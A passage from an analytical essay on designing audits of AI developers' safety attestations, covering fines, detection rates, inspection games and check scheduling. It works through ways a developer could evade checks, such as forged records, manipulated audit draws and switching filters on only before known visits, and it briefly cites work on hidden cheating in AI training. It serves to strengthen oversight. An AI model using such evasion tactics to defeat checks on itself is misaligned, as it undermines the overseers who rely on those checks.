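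It would be rash to assume that AI developers dislike risk. Shareholders with stakes in many companies may care mainly about the average outcome, and a developer that expects to fail unless its next model succeeds may prefer to gamble. Becker showed that if an offender dislikes risk, raising the punishment by 10% deters more than raising the probability of conviction by 10%. If the offender likes risk, the reverse is true. Becker cited state data on seven serious crimes in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect, and inferred that these offenders liked risk. Data on such crimes are poor evidence about AI companies, but the finding does weaken the case for replacing most checks with very large fines.

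Very large fines also do harm when people dislike risk. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine is then usually below the maximum, because the harm a maximum fine does to the few who pay it outweighs what the authorities save on checks.

### Limits on what a developer can lose

A sanction deters only up to the amount the developer can lose. If the fictional developer has $200 million, a $600 million fine deters it no more than a $200 million one, and the required detection probability rises from 6.25% to 16.7%. The verifier then has to check about a quarter of all attestations. If the developer has only $10 million, the required probability is 80%, and the verifier has to draw about 150 records every year instead of 100. A poor developer that could gain a lot by falsifying therefore needs more checking than a rich one, which is a problem for rules that focus on the largest companies.

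A legal maximum on fines has the same effect even on a company that could pay much more, and the maximums in current AI laws vary widely. A regulator that cannot raise the fine can look for other penalties, such as suspending sales. Polinsky and Shavell recommend exhausting fines before turning to prison, because a fine only transfers money while prison burdens everyone. But they add that the threat of prison costs the state little if it works, since the state pays for a sentence only when someone serves it.

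The penalty for a false attestation could fall on the company or on the person who signed it. A fine on the signatory alone would be weak, because few employees could pay it in full and the company would escape the rest. A large company could also reimburse the signatory. Fining the company is therefore better, but the company can only cut an employee's pay or dismiss them, which may not stop someone determined to meet a release date. For such cases, Polinsky and Shavell see value in personal criminal liability, even when the company can pay the whole fine.

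A very large penalty can also fail to deter because courts may be reluctant to impose it. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems too severe. If a tribunal would impose the $600 million sanction in only half of proven cases, and the developer would otherwise keep its gain unpunished, the verifier has to check about 19% of attestations instead of 10%. The size of the penalty may also affect the verifier's willingness to investigate, which is a question for game theory.

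### False accusations and the range of workable sanctions

The analysis so far has assumed that checks never lead to sanctions against honest developers. In practice, a verifier may mistake an honest error for a forgery. Such mistakes are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence. A developer compares the sanction it expects if it lies with the sanction it expects if it tells the truth, and the risk of a false accusation narrows the difference. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals reduce deterrence in the same way.

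Let c be the checking rate, d the chance that a check exposes a real falsification, and e the chance that it wrongly condemns an honest developer. If falsifiers keep their gains, deterrence requires:

R ≥ G / (c × (d − e))

There is also an upper limit if developers can stay out of the scheme, for example because it is a voluntary certification programme or because they can leave the market. Suppose that taking part is worth V to an honest developer after the costs of compliance. It will stay out if the sanctions it expects to suffer by mistake come to more than V, so the sanction must also satisfy:

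R ≤ V / (c × e)

This is a simple model of one decision, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose the verifier checks one attestation in ten, 5% of checks on honest developers end in a false accusation, and taking part is worth $20 million. The sanction must then be at least $663 million to deter the fictional developer and at most $4 billion to keep honest developers in the scheme. If 25% of checks on honest developers ended in a false accusation, the minimum would rise to $993 million and the maximum would fall to $800 million, so no sanction would do both.

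Checking more often does not fix this, because it lowers both limits in the same proportion and an empty range stays empty. In this example, the workable range disappears when the false accusation rate passes about 22%, whatever the checking rate. The remedies are to make checks more accurate, make taking part more valuable, or reduce the gain from lying.

Greater accuracy usually involves a tradeoff, because a higher standard of proof protects honest developers but lets more falsifiers escape. The tradeoff can be well worth making. Suppose a second examiner reviews every accusation, cutting false accusations from 5% to 1% and successful detections from 65% to 60%. The minimum sanction rises slightly, from $663 million to $678 million, while the maximum rises from $4 billion to $20 billion.

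Fear of false accusation also changes how honest developers behave. Polinsky and Shavell describe how people often take excessive precautions to avoid being mistakenly found at fault. Some extra care with safety records would be welcome, but a developer could also protect itself by making its attestations too vague to contradict.

### Spending on concealment

The calculations above treat the chance that a check succeeds as fixed, but a developer can spend money to reduce it. It might forge the raw transcripts as well as the summary, or keep incriminating discussions out of company email. Heyes (1994) reports extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine.

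Suppose the fictional developer can spend $5 million on better forgeries, which reduce a check's chance of exposing falsification from 65% to 20%. With checks on one attestation in ten and the $573 million sanction from the table, falsification breaks even without the better forgeries and brings an average profit of about $23 million with them. To deter it, the verifier has to check about 29% of attestations, or the sanction has to rise to $1.71 billion.

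The larger sanction raises the value of these forgeries to a developer that has decided to lie, from about $28 million to about $79 million, so the developer can justify spending more on even better ones. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, concluded more generally that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best when offenders can spend money to avoid detection. More frequent checks also make concealment more valuable, but a verifier can counter concealment directly with better tests.

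Advance warning may make the problem worse. According to *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, which builds on Malik's work, the best fine is the maximum for surprise inspections but may be lower for announced ones. A sealed record limits what a developer can do with a warning.

A developer might instead manipulate the draw. If a public random number selects the sample, the developer could secretly seal several versions of the same file, see which records each version would have to reveal, and show the verifier only a version whose sample looks clean. The developer is then caught only if every version's sample exposes the fraud. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that when a single draw has a 10% chance of exposing the fraud, five hidden attempts raise the sanction needed to deter it from nine times the gain to 99,999 times, or about $4 trillion for the fictional developer.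 No legislature will enact a penalty that large, so the verifier has to prevent repeated draws, for example by accepting only one sealed file for each attestation.

Forgery has costs of its own, and so does honesty. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, include both in a model of AI agents that submit claims to each other under random audits. Their printed condition for deterrence has the signs of the two costs reversed, but their payoff equations lead to the right version:

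p ≥ (G + cost of an honest report − cost of a false one) / (G + R)

This matters when a developer invents results for tests it never ran. If the real tests would have cost $10 million and inventing the results costs $1 million, a $600 million sanction deters the developer only if the probability of detection is 7.7% instead of 6.25%, which means checking about 12% of attestations. Expensive safety tests are therefore more tempting to fake, and attestations about them need more checking.

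### Lower penalties for developers that confess

Once a developer has lied, a high penalty gives it a reason to keep lying. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that the authorities can encourage confessions without weakening deterrence. They set the penalty for a confession equal to the average penalty that the offender would face by staying silent:

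penalty after confessing = p × full penalty

Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%. An offender who stays silent pays $100 on average, so confessing for a fine of $99 is slightly better. Someone deciding whether to offend still faces almost the same expected fine.

If one attestation in ten is checked and the sanction is $613 million, the fictional developer's penalty for confessing comes to $40 million. This equals its gain from lying, because the sanction was the smallest that would deter it. A developer that confesses should therefore lose what it gained and little more. A complete amnesty would be a mistake, because the developer could lie, collect the $40 million, confess and keep the money.

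Kaplow and Shavell argue that a suspect who confesses before the police have much evidence should get a large penalty reduction, and one who waits until they have a strong case should get a small one. When the verifier announces that it will check the fictional developer's attestation, the probability of detection rises from 6.5% to 65%, so the penalty for confessing should rise from $40 million to about $400 million. Regulators should therefore end the period for low-penalty corrections before they announce which attestations they will check.

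Confessions save the verifier the work of investigating those who confess. For safety attestations, the more important benefit is probably that false claims come to light sooner. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a toxic leak, which is easier to contain if the company reports it early. People who rely on a false safety claim likewise need to know soon that it is false.

Checks still have to continue. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, when violations differ in severity, the authorities should most often examine people who report no violation and least often those who admit the worst violations. A verifier should therefore direct most of its checks at clean attestations. The model also implies that if every falsifier confesses, anyone whom a later check finds guilty has been wrongly accused. Real falsifiers will not all confess, but a generous discount for confessing makes it more important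 to review accusations against people who maintain that they told the truth.

Kaplow and Shavell observe that discounts for confessing are often too small in practice to make it worthwhile, and that some offenders underestimate their risk of detection or know it is unusually low. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, reached the related conclusion that penalising detected cheating when training AI models can favour hidden cheating unless honest reports are also rewarded.

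A company may also be unaware that it has anything to report, as with the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A lower penalty for self-reporting can't make a developer report an error it doesn't know about, but it can affect how hard the developer looks for errors. Polinsky and Shavell cite work showing that corporations may avoid monitoring their employees if finding and reporting a violation would make them liable. The penalty for a mistake that a developer finds and reports therefore has to be lower than what the developer would expect to lose by never looking.

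## Games against a developer who knows the audit policy

So far, the verifier has picked a checking rate and kept to it. In practice, a verifier may be tempted to skip checks that it expects to find nothing. The developer can work out when this will happen, just as the verifier can work out when the developer will be tempted to lie. Game theorists model this situation as an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces these models to 1960s work on arms control and surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

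### The basic inspection game

Suppose the fictional developer faces a $600 million sanction and loses its $40 million gain if the verifier catches it falsifying. A check of 100 records exposes the falsification 65% of the time. Suppose also that a check costs the verifier $1 million, an undetected falsification does $100 million of harm to the public, and a detected one does $20 million because some people have already relied on it. Each cell below gives the average result in millions of dollars, first for the developer and then for the verifier.

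| | Verifier checks | Verifier does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is honest | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Developer falsifies | −376, −49 | +40, −100 |

None of the four outcomes is stable. The verifier saves money by not checking an honest developer, but a developer who isn't checked gains by falsifying. The verifier then wants to check, which makes honesty the developer's better choice again. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) treats this conflict as the key feature of inspection games. The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, is for both to choose at random.

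Each side's probability has to leave the other side indifferent. If the verifier checks with probability p, the developer is indifferent when:

−376p + 40(1 − p) = 0

This gives a checking rate of 9.6%. A check on a falsifier costs $1 million and prevents $52 million of harm on average (65% of the $80 million difference between an undetected and a detected falsification). The verifier is therefore indifferent between checking and not checking when the developer falsifies one time in 52, or 1.9% of the time. Companies presumably don't decide at random whether to commit fraud, so a more natural interpretation of the 1.9% is the share of falsifiers among many developers that look alike to the verifier.

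### Why a larger penalty may not reduce cheating

If the legislature doubles the fine to $1.2 billion, the equilibrium checking rate falls from 9.6% to 5.0%, but the falsification rate stays at 1.9%. The falsification rate depends only on the verifier's costs and benefits, which do not include the fine. If falsification became rarer than 1.9%, checks would no longer be worth their cost, and the verifier would cut back until falsifying became profitable again. The higher fine therefore saves money on checks without reducing falsification. Researchers have tested this prediction in laboratory experiments.

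A government can reduce falsification in this game only by changing the verifier's incentives. Halving the cost of a check would halve the falsification rate. If the verifier could keep the fines, the rate would fall to about 0.2%, because catching a falsifier would be so profitable. But the verifier would then also have a reason to treat honest mistakes as forgery.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a game between an AI solver, which answers questions, and an AI auditor, which decides whether to have the answers examined. In equilibrium, the solver's rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards and costs, and the auditing rate depends only on the solver's incentives. They therefore adjust both models' rewards during training, which reduced hallucinated answers by up to 52% in programming tests with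 a small language model. Similarly, a legislature that raises the fine for falsification should set the verifier's budget and rewards at the same time.

### What the verifier gains from a binding audit policy

The penalty paradox arises because the verifier is free to cut back on audits. In 1966, Michael Maschler studied an inspector who announces the odds of an inspection and cannot later change them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this analysis and gives a general solution for games like the one in the table. The developer sees the announced rate before it acts, and it always falsifies if the rate is below 9.6% and never does if the rate is higher. The verifier should therefore announce a rate slightly above 9.6%, such as 10%.

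A binding policy cuts the verifier's average loss per attestation from $1.92 million to $0.1 million, which is the cost of the checks. The developer's average payoff is zero either way. The verifier checks about as often as before, but it continues to check after falsification has stopped. Higher penalties also become useful again. With a $1.2 billion sanction, the verifier can announce a checking rate just above 5% and still deter all falsification.

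Knowing the audit odds does not help the developer, because it still does not know which attestations the verifier will draw. The developer also can't gain the verifier's advantage of committing first, because it can't openly announce that it will break the rules. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) extends the analysis of procedures announced in advance to inspections that sometimes raise false alarms. Under reasonable assumptions, the inspected party still complies.

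The commitment has to be credible, because a developer that expects the verifier to skip the announced checks will act as if the verifier had never committed to them. Von Stengel suggests using a roulette wheel, or a similar device with verifiable odds, to decide whether each inspection takes place. Some election officials do something similar when they roll dice in public to select ballots. A legislature could also fix the rate and the budget in law, and the verifier could publish each draw along with proof that it carried out the check.

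It seems best for the binding policy to set a minimum rate of checks, so that the verifier can add more after a tip or an incident. The developer must also never learn that the verifier has used up its checks for the year. In Von Stengel's multi-period version of the game, the inspected party complies while inspections remain and then violates as often as it can.

### More checks for favourable reports

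A developer gains nothing by falsely reporting that its model failed a safety test, so checking such reports does little to deter falsification. In 1979, Robert Townsend applied similar reasoning to loans. Inspecting a borrower's business costs the lender money, and the lender has little reason to do it when the borrower repays in full, so it inspects when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied random audits, in which even a suspicious report might not be checked. For safety attestations, the suspicious reports are the unusually favourable ones, such as one claiming a refusal rate far above those of similar models.

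Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, work out how much more often a verifier should check favourable reports. In their model, each of many agents has a private type, such as a true income or test result, and reports a type that may be false. Higher reports earn higher payments. Before the agents report, the verifier commits to a checking rate for each possible report. A check always exposes a lie, and the liar pays a penalty that depends on the report. If several equilibria are possible, the agents choose the worst one for the verifier.

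To apply this to AI, suppose that test results can be poor, fair or clean. Releasing a model is worth $10 million with a poor result, $25 million with a fair one and $40 million with a clean one. The penalty for a false report is $200 million, and the verifier checks 5% of fair reports and 10% of clean ones. The average value of each lie is:

- falsely reporting "fair": 25 − 5% × 200 = $15 million
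- falsely reporting "clean": 40 − 10% × 200 = $20 million

Developers with poor results would earn only $10 million by telling the truth, so they report clean results. Those with fair results earn $25 million honestly, which is more than any lie would earn them. Das and colleagues prove that there is always a threshold like this, with agents below it lying and agents above it telling the truth. The best lie is worth the same to every agent, because the penalty does not depend on the true result, but telling the truth is worth more to agents with better results. The developers most likely to falsify are therefore the ones with the worst results, so even a low overall rate of falsification could conceal the most dangerous models.

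To make everyone honest, the verifier has to reduce the value of each lie to less than $10 million. Checking only clean reports more often would lead developers with poor results to claim fair ones instead. The verifier needs to check just over 15% of clean reports and 7.5% of fair ones, and need not check poor reports. If 40 of 100 developers have clean results, 30 have fair ones and 30 have poor ones, this takes about eight checks, compared with 15 if the verifier checked 15% of all reports.

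The checking rate should rise gradually with the value of the claim. If the verifier checked only refusal rates above 95%, a dishonest developer would report 94.9%. Under a rising rate, honest developers with excellent results also face more checks, so a high false accusation rate would hurt the safest developers most.

A verifier with a fixed number of checks has a further problem, because false clean reports spread its checks more thinly. If all 100 developers in this example claim a clean result and the verifier has only seven checks, each claim faces at most a 7% chance of a check on average, and a false clean report is worth $26 million, so even developers with fair results prefer to lie. Das and colleagues prove that if the budget is below a certain level, here 7.5 checks, it is an equilibrium for everyone to claim the top result, whatever the audit policy. A verifier should therefore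 promise to check a set share of clean claims instead of a set number. It also needs the capacity for at least 15 checks in case everyone claims a clean result, even though it expects to need only about eight.

Das and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, an auditor gains nothing by adapting the policy to the pattern of reports, for example by checking more when suspiciously many developers claim clean results. Each developer cares only about the checking rates it will face, so an adaptive policy cannot create any equilibrium that a fixed policy could not. The threat of checking everyone lets an adaptive policy rule out bad equilibria, but a well-chosen fixed policy does just as well if penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments.

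The result also assumes so many agents that no single report affects the overall pattern. This may be true of benefit claimants, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and one company's report can change the pattern noticeably. Das and colleagues list small numbers of agents and imperfect checks as open problems. Their result concerns audits that adapt to reports, so it isn't evidence against triggers based on other information, such as a whistleblower's tip.

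Another finding suits benefit fraud better than AI safety. When checks are expensive and nearly everyone deserves the top payment, the best policy can be to let the others claim it falsely. A verifier that uses this method for dangerous capabilities has to include a realistic estimate of the harm from a false safety claim, or the resulting policy may be to tolerate such claims.

### Whether to announce what will be checked

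An auditor can announce how likely a check is without announcing what it will target. In 2006, the economist Edward Lazear analysed whether to announce targets, comparing police who patrol only some roads with schools that test only some topics. Secrecy is better when the incentive to behave well is strong enough to work even when spread over everything that could be checked. When the incentive is too weak for that, announcing the targets at least secures good behaviour in the areas that will be checked.

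Suppose the fictional developer makes ten separate attestations, each worth $40 million to falsify, and the verifier can check one a year. With a $600 million sanction, the verifier should pick one at random, since a 10% checking rate is enough to deter falsification of all ten. With a $200 million sanction, deterrence requires a rate of about 26%, so choosing secretly among all ten would not deter falsification of any of them. The verifier would do better to announce that it will choose at random among the three most important attestations. Each of those then has a 33% chance of being checked, which is enough to deter falsification, but the developer can safely falsify the other seven. Announcing targets is therefore a second-best policy for a verifier with too few checks or too small a sanction to protect every attestation.

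*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an auditor should announce how intensive its checks will be. It considers companies that must remove the influence of a person's data from a trained model on request, known as machine unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes the model perform worse, so companies are tempted to do it superficially. The auditor runs statistical tests, each of which may miss a violation, and fines a company that fails any of them.

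In this model, the auditor always does better by its own measure if it commits to a number of tests and announces it in advance. But that measure includes fine revenue and testing costs as well as compliance. If the auditor puts enough weight on money, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and companies unlearn less thoroughly. The government therefore has to make sure that the auditor's goals are about safety.

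Lin and colleagues also found that when fines are high and deletion requests are numerous, the best number of tests can fall as requests rise, because companies then comply so poorly that a few tests are enough to catch them. A decline in checks therefore doesn't necessarily mean that compliance is improving.

Developers who know what an audit targets may also shift their safety work in response. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an auditor who sees only statistics with noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor decides how to divide accuracy and follow-up investigations among harms. The developer sees this division and puts more effort into reducing the harms that the auditor is more likely to notice.

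In one example, three harms are equally large, but society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. When the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer's efforts leave 84% of each harm in place. When the auditor concentrates on the first, 69% of that harm remains, along with 95% of each of the other two. Total harm weighted by importance falls by about 5%, but the unweighted total rises by about 3%. Concentrating the audit therefore helps only if the auditor has judged the importance of each harm correctly.

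Nobody lies in Burnat and Davidson's model, so re-verifying the developer's attestations more often would not solve the problem. The verifier has to keep some attention on every serious risk, including those the developer has made no claim about.

### The auditor's own reasons to look

Hired auditors who are paid for catching violations can have the same problem as a verifier without a binding policy, because they earn nothing once they have deterred everyone. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models a market in which auditors choose whether to invest in good tests, and AI companies observe this choice before deciding how safely to work. Good tests cost the auditor one unit of money and expose unsafe companies 60% of the time, while bad tests cost nothing extra and find nothing. The government cannot tell directly which auditors have invested.

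Suppose the government pays a bounty of 1.2 units for each unsafe company caught. When an auditor invests, the companies it audits become safe, so it earns no bounties and loses one unit. An auditor that doesn't invest also earns no bounties but loses nothing. In the simulations, auditors learned not to invest and companies remained unsafe, even when bounties were larger.

Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 units and take the money back from any auditor found to have missed an unsafe company. An auditor that invests nets 0.2 units, because its companies behave safely and it keeps the payment, while one that does not invest ends up with nothing. In the simulations, this led many auditors to invest and many companies to work safely at intermediate levels of risk, where companies would otherwise cut corners although society would prefer them not to. At the highest levels of risk,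 companies in the model work safely even without audits.

The scheme works only if the government can discover unsafe behaviour that an auditor missed, for example by investigating incidents or repeating a sample of audits. In the model, very large payments also lead auditors to slow down companies even where the risks are low. A field trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested related changes to auditors' incentives. For safety attestations, the model suggests that governments should pay auditors for the check itself and penalise them for proven misses, instead of paying for each forgery found.

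### Unknown gains and imperfect reasoning

These games assume that both sides know the payoffs. Under a binding policy, underestimating the developer's gain can be very costly. If the gain is $80 million, deterring falsification requires the 18% checking rate calculated earlier. With an announced rate of 10%, the developer would falsify every time, and the verifier's average loss would rise from $0.1 million to about $95 million per attestation. Announcing 19% would cost $90,000 more, which is worthwhile if the chance of a gain that high exceeds about 1 in 1,000.

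Das and colleagues give an example with a similarly sharp drop in the verifier's payoff. When the checking rate is just above 25%, everyone tells the truth and the payoff is almost 1.875. At exactly 25%, some agents are indifferent, and in the worst case they all lie and the payoff is 0.25. A verifier should therefore leave a generous margin above the calculated minimum.

If the verifier announces its checking rate, the developer doesn't have to guess the verifier's costs, but it still has to estimate the chance that a check would expose its forgery, and it may get this wrong. If the fictional developer believes that the chance is 30% instead of 65%, deterring it takes a checking rate of 21%. The verifier could correct such overconfidence by publishing how often its staff detect forged records planted as a test.

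Even players who respond sensibly to experience may never reach the equilibrium. Agarwal and colleagues note that the random equilibrium in their game is generally not stable when both sides adjust gradually. A verifier might, for example, cut checks after several years of finding little falsification, then increase them again when falsification returns. In Bova's simulations, too, auditors sometimes became complacent under the better payment scheme, and unsafe behaviour returned. A legal minimum checking rate would limit how far the verifier could cut back.

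## Models of fixed, random and triggered checks

A legal minimum checking rate does not specify when checks should take place. So far, the fictional developer has filed one attestation a year and faced at most one check on it. But some attestations describe a continuing state, such as a filter that is always running, and a developer could falsify one for a few weeks and then stop. For these, the verifier needs to set a rate in checks per year and choose between fixed dates, random dates and dates that depend on events.

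### Checks at a constant random rate

Suppose checks arrive at random, at an average of λ (lambda) per year, and the chance of a check tomorrow is always the same, however recent the last one was. Mathematicians call this a Poisson process. Over a short period of t years, a developer that falsifies gains g × t, where g is its gain per year. The chance of a check in that period is about λ × t. The check exposes the falsification with probability d, and the developer then loses the sanction R. Falsification doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

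λ × t × d × R ≥ g × t

The length of the period cancels out:

λ × d × R ≥ g

The developer in this calculation keeps whatever it gained before the check. With a gain of $40 million a year and a 65% chance that a check exposes the falsification, the rule gives these rates:

| Sanction | Checks needed per year | Average time between checks |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 61.5 | 6 days |
| $20 million | 3.1 | 4 months |
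| $600 million | 0.10 | 10 years |

In the first row, checks every six days are enough even though the sanction is smaller than the $40 million gain. The developer earns about $110,000 a day, or $650,000 between checks, which is also what it expects to lose at the next check. No amount of checking worked in the earlier case because the whole $40 million had arrived before the check, and the developer kept it even after paying the smaller sanction. Frequent checks can therefore make up for a small sanction only if the gain builds up gradually. If most of it arrives on the day of release, the verifier has to check before release, or the sanction has to exceed the gain.

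Under this rule, doubling a check's chance of detecting falsification, d, has the same effect as doubling the number of checks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which covers audits of companies that hold personal data, argues that the length of the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it, because automated tests can raise that rate at almost no extra cost. This advice suits a verifier whose checks are weak, but d cannot exceed 1, so even perfect checks would cut the rates in the table by only 35%. In Wong's *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (2022), the verifier designs the checks as well as scheduling them. When the aim is lasting effort, the best scheme is still a Poisson process, which produces rare but informative bad news that ends the relationship immediately. Over time, the news becomes more precise and less frequent.

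### Evidence that lasts and evidence that vanishes

The λdR rule applies when a check can expose only what is happening at the time of the check. For example, if a developer switches off a filter to save computing costs and nothing logs the change, a check can expose this only while the filter is off. The rule does not apply to a forged test record, because the record stays in the archive, where a later verifier may find it.

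*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three yearly audits have a 69% chance. The 69% figure assumes that the fault is present at every audit. If the company repairs it after the first audit and leaves no trace, the chance of detection is only 32%.

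If a forged attestation stays checkable for T years, the chance that random checks ever expose it is:

1 − e^(−λ × d × T)

This chance has to reach 6.7% to deter the fictional developer with a $600 million sanction. That takes a checking rate of 10.6% a year if the records last for one year, but only 2.1% if they last for five. With five-year records, the verifier makes far fewer visits but reads almost as much, because each visit covers five yearly files instead of one. The calculation also assumes that every check draws a new sample, and that a forgery good enough to pass one check may still fail the next.

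The rate can fall this far only if each forged attestation carries its own sanction. If a single $600 million sanction covers all the forgeries found in a visit, a developer that forges every year loses the same amount for five forgeries as for one, and the verifier needs a checking rate of about 6.7% to deter it.

When an audit finds cheating, following it with audits of past records also deters cheating better than following it with audits of future ones. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes a 1993 tax experiment by Alm and colleagues, in which an audit that found cheating led to further audits of either earlier or later years. People complied less when the extra audits covered later years, because they could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly for the next two years. Cason and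 Gangadharan note that pollution inspectors often can't check past years, because nobody can measure last year's emissions today.

A verifier of AI systems can often avoid this problem by making the evidence last. For example, a regulator could require the developer to add the filter's status to a sealed log every hour, and count any missing hour as a fault. Counting missing hours matters because the same failure can switch off both the filter and the log, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

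### Preparing for a known date

Suppose the verifier visits every 1 December, and the developer runs its filter only from late November until the visit is over. The filter is working at every visit, so if no log exists, the probability of detection is zero. A larger sanction would not deter the developer, and neither would a second fixed visit in June. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which compares ways to time reviews inside AI companies, warns that a predictable schedule may also give a developer time for less blatant preparation, such as curating documents and influencing how its staff behave.

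A single surprise visit a year still leaves the developer safe from inspection for the rest of the year after the visit. Checks that occur at random at a constant rate leave no such safe period. At 3.1 checks a year, the chance of at least one visit in the next month is about 23%, whether the last visit was yesterday or a year ago.

Fixed inspection dates are much less of a problem when the evidence lasts. If the developer seals its test records as it creates them, an inspector who visits in December can expose what it wrote in March.

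### When fixed dates are better

Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, modelled a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes at random moments. Effort makes high quality more likely. The firm's income depends on its reputation, and an inspection makes its true quality public, so a bad result hurts even without a fine. Slacking today costs the firm something only if the effect lasts until the next inspection, so a distant inspection motivates it less than a near one. Let a be the rate at which this motivation fades with distance, which is the interest rate plus the rate at which quality changes. Let q, between 0 and 1, measure how tempting it is to slack. Then:

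longest fixed gap that works = ln(1/q) / a

lowest random rate that works = a × q / (1 − q)

With a = 1 per year and q = 0.5, fixed inspections can be at most 0.69 years apart, or 1.44 a year, while random inspections are sufficient at an average of one a year. With a weaker temptation of q = 0.2, a fixed schedule needs 0.62 inspections a year and a random one needs an average of 0.25. The fixed schedule needs more because it has to motivate the firm even on the day after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, so it provides more motivation than necessary on every other day.

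If the verifier also wants information for its own sake, random visits are less useful, because it learns little from a visit soon after the last one. When information is the main aim, Varas and colleagues find that periodic reviews are best, citing regular aircraft safety checks as an example. When both aims matter, the best policy may be a mixture. After an inspection, each firm gets a "holiday" during which it is not inspected. When the holiday ends, the verifier inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest on a list for random inspection. In the example with q = 0.5, the verifier would have to inspect about 28% of firms immediately after a three-month holiday, and the average would rise only from 1 to 1.04 inspections a year.

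That seems a minor drawback compared with making pointless repeat visits, but the break from inspections works only because slacking has a lasting effect on quality. A developer that could switch off a filter for three months without leaving a trace would probably do so.

The best timing can also depend on the task. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) cites a model in which random inspections are best when the task is to avoid a breakdown, and fixed ones when it is to achieve a breakthrough. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse before a distant inspection, so such an inspection hardly deters it, and the verifier needs a threat that is always near. An entrepreneur who diverts an investor's money makes a breakthrough less likely, so the project tends to last longer and the entrepreneur will probably still be there on the inspection date. Fixed and random schedules cost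 the same if misconduct does not affect how long the project lasts and an inspection always reveals past misconduct. Keeping safeguards running is more like the bank's task, which favours random checks, but the case for them is weaker when evidence of misconduct lasts.

All these results assume that the verifier carries out the inspections it has promised. Achim and Knoepfle's model drops this assumption. An earlier version of their paper, *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021; Wagner now publishes as Achim), explains how timing affects a verifier that is tempted to skip inspections. If the date is fixed, the firm notices immediately when nobody comes, concludes that the verifier has stopped watching, and stops complying. This is worse for the verifier than carrying out the inspection. If the date is random, the firm can't tell whether an inspection was skipped or just wasn't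 due, so the verifier can skip inspections unnoticed. A verifier that can't commit to inspecting therefore gains nothing from random dates and does best with fixed ones.

With a binding policy, random inspections cost less than fixed ones. Suppose a firm can lose at most 100 times its yearly cost of compliance, the discount rate is 10%, and events that could change its compliance occur once a year on average. After each event, a firm that makes a full effort has a 90% chance of being compliant. Achim and Knoepfle's formulas then require either a fixed inspection every 3.8 years or a 1.4% chance of a random inspection each year. If the events occur ten times a year, the gap between fixed inspections shrinks to about seven months, while the yearly chance of a random inspection falls slightly to 1.3%. Fixed inspections must be more frequent when compliance can change quickly, because a firm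 that has lapsed will probably be compliant again by the next scheduled date.

The fixed schedule also requires that a firm reporting a breach pay a steady fine until it complies again, plus a lump sum that starts at zero after each inspection and rises until the next. Without the rising lump sum, the firm might say nothing and hope to fix the problem before the next inspection.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make random inspections credible. One is to have one body plan the inspections and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank conducts them, so the planner saves nothing by skipping one. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group every year and publish the results. A public database of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covered more than 44,000 facilities inspected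 in the year to April 2021. There are only a few leading AI developers, but each may file many attestations, so a verifier could publish the share it checked.

If neither arrangement is possible, fixed dates are a reasonable choice for sealed records but are no use for evidence that vanishes. For that evidence, the verifier might instead promise a minimum number of visits a year without giving dates. The developer can see at the end of the year whether the verifier kept its promise. The verifier should sometimes exceed the minimum, so that the developer can't be sure which visit is the last.

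### Closer watch after a failed check

A failed check can trigger more checks. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington used this idea to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, firms in a watched group face more inspections and higher fines than firms in a lenient group. A firm that fails an inspection in the lenient group moves to the watched group, and it can return only after passing an inspection there. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which regulators tolerate some violations to obtain more compliance elsewhere.

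Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme with students, using these numbers in one version:

| | Lenient group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying per period | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine per period of violating | 10 | 150 |

A firm that passes an inspection in the watched group has a 90% chance of moving back to the lenient one, and the game has a 90% chance of continuing after each period. In the watched group, complying costs 200 per period, while violating costs an average of 150 in fines. But a firm that starts there and always violates can never leave, so it expects to pay 1,500 in total. If it complies whenever it is in the watched group and violates whenever it is in the lenient one, it expects to pay only 877. The chance of returning to lenient treatment makes complying worthwhile, even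 though the fine alone would not. The students responded less sharply than this calculation predicts, complying 63% of the time in the watched group and 11% in the lenient one.

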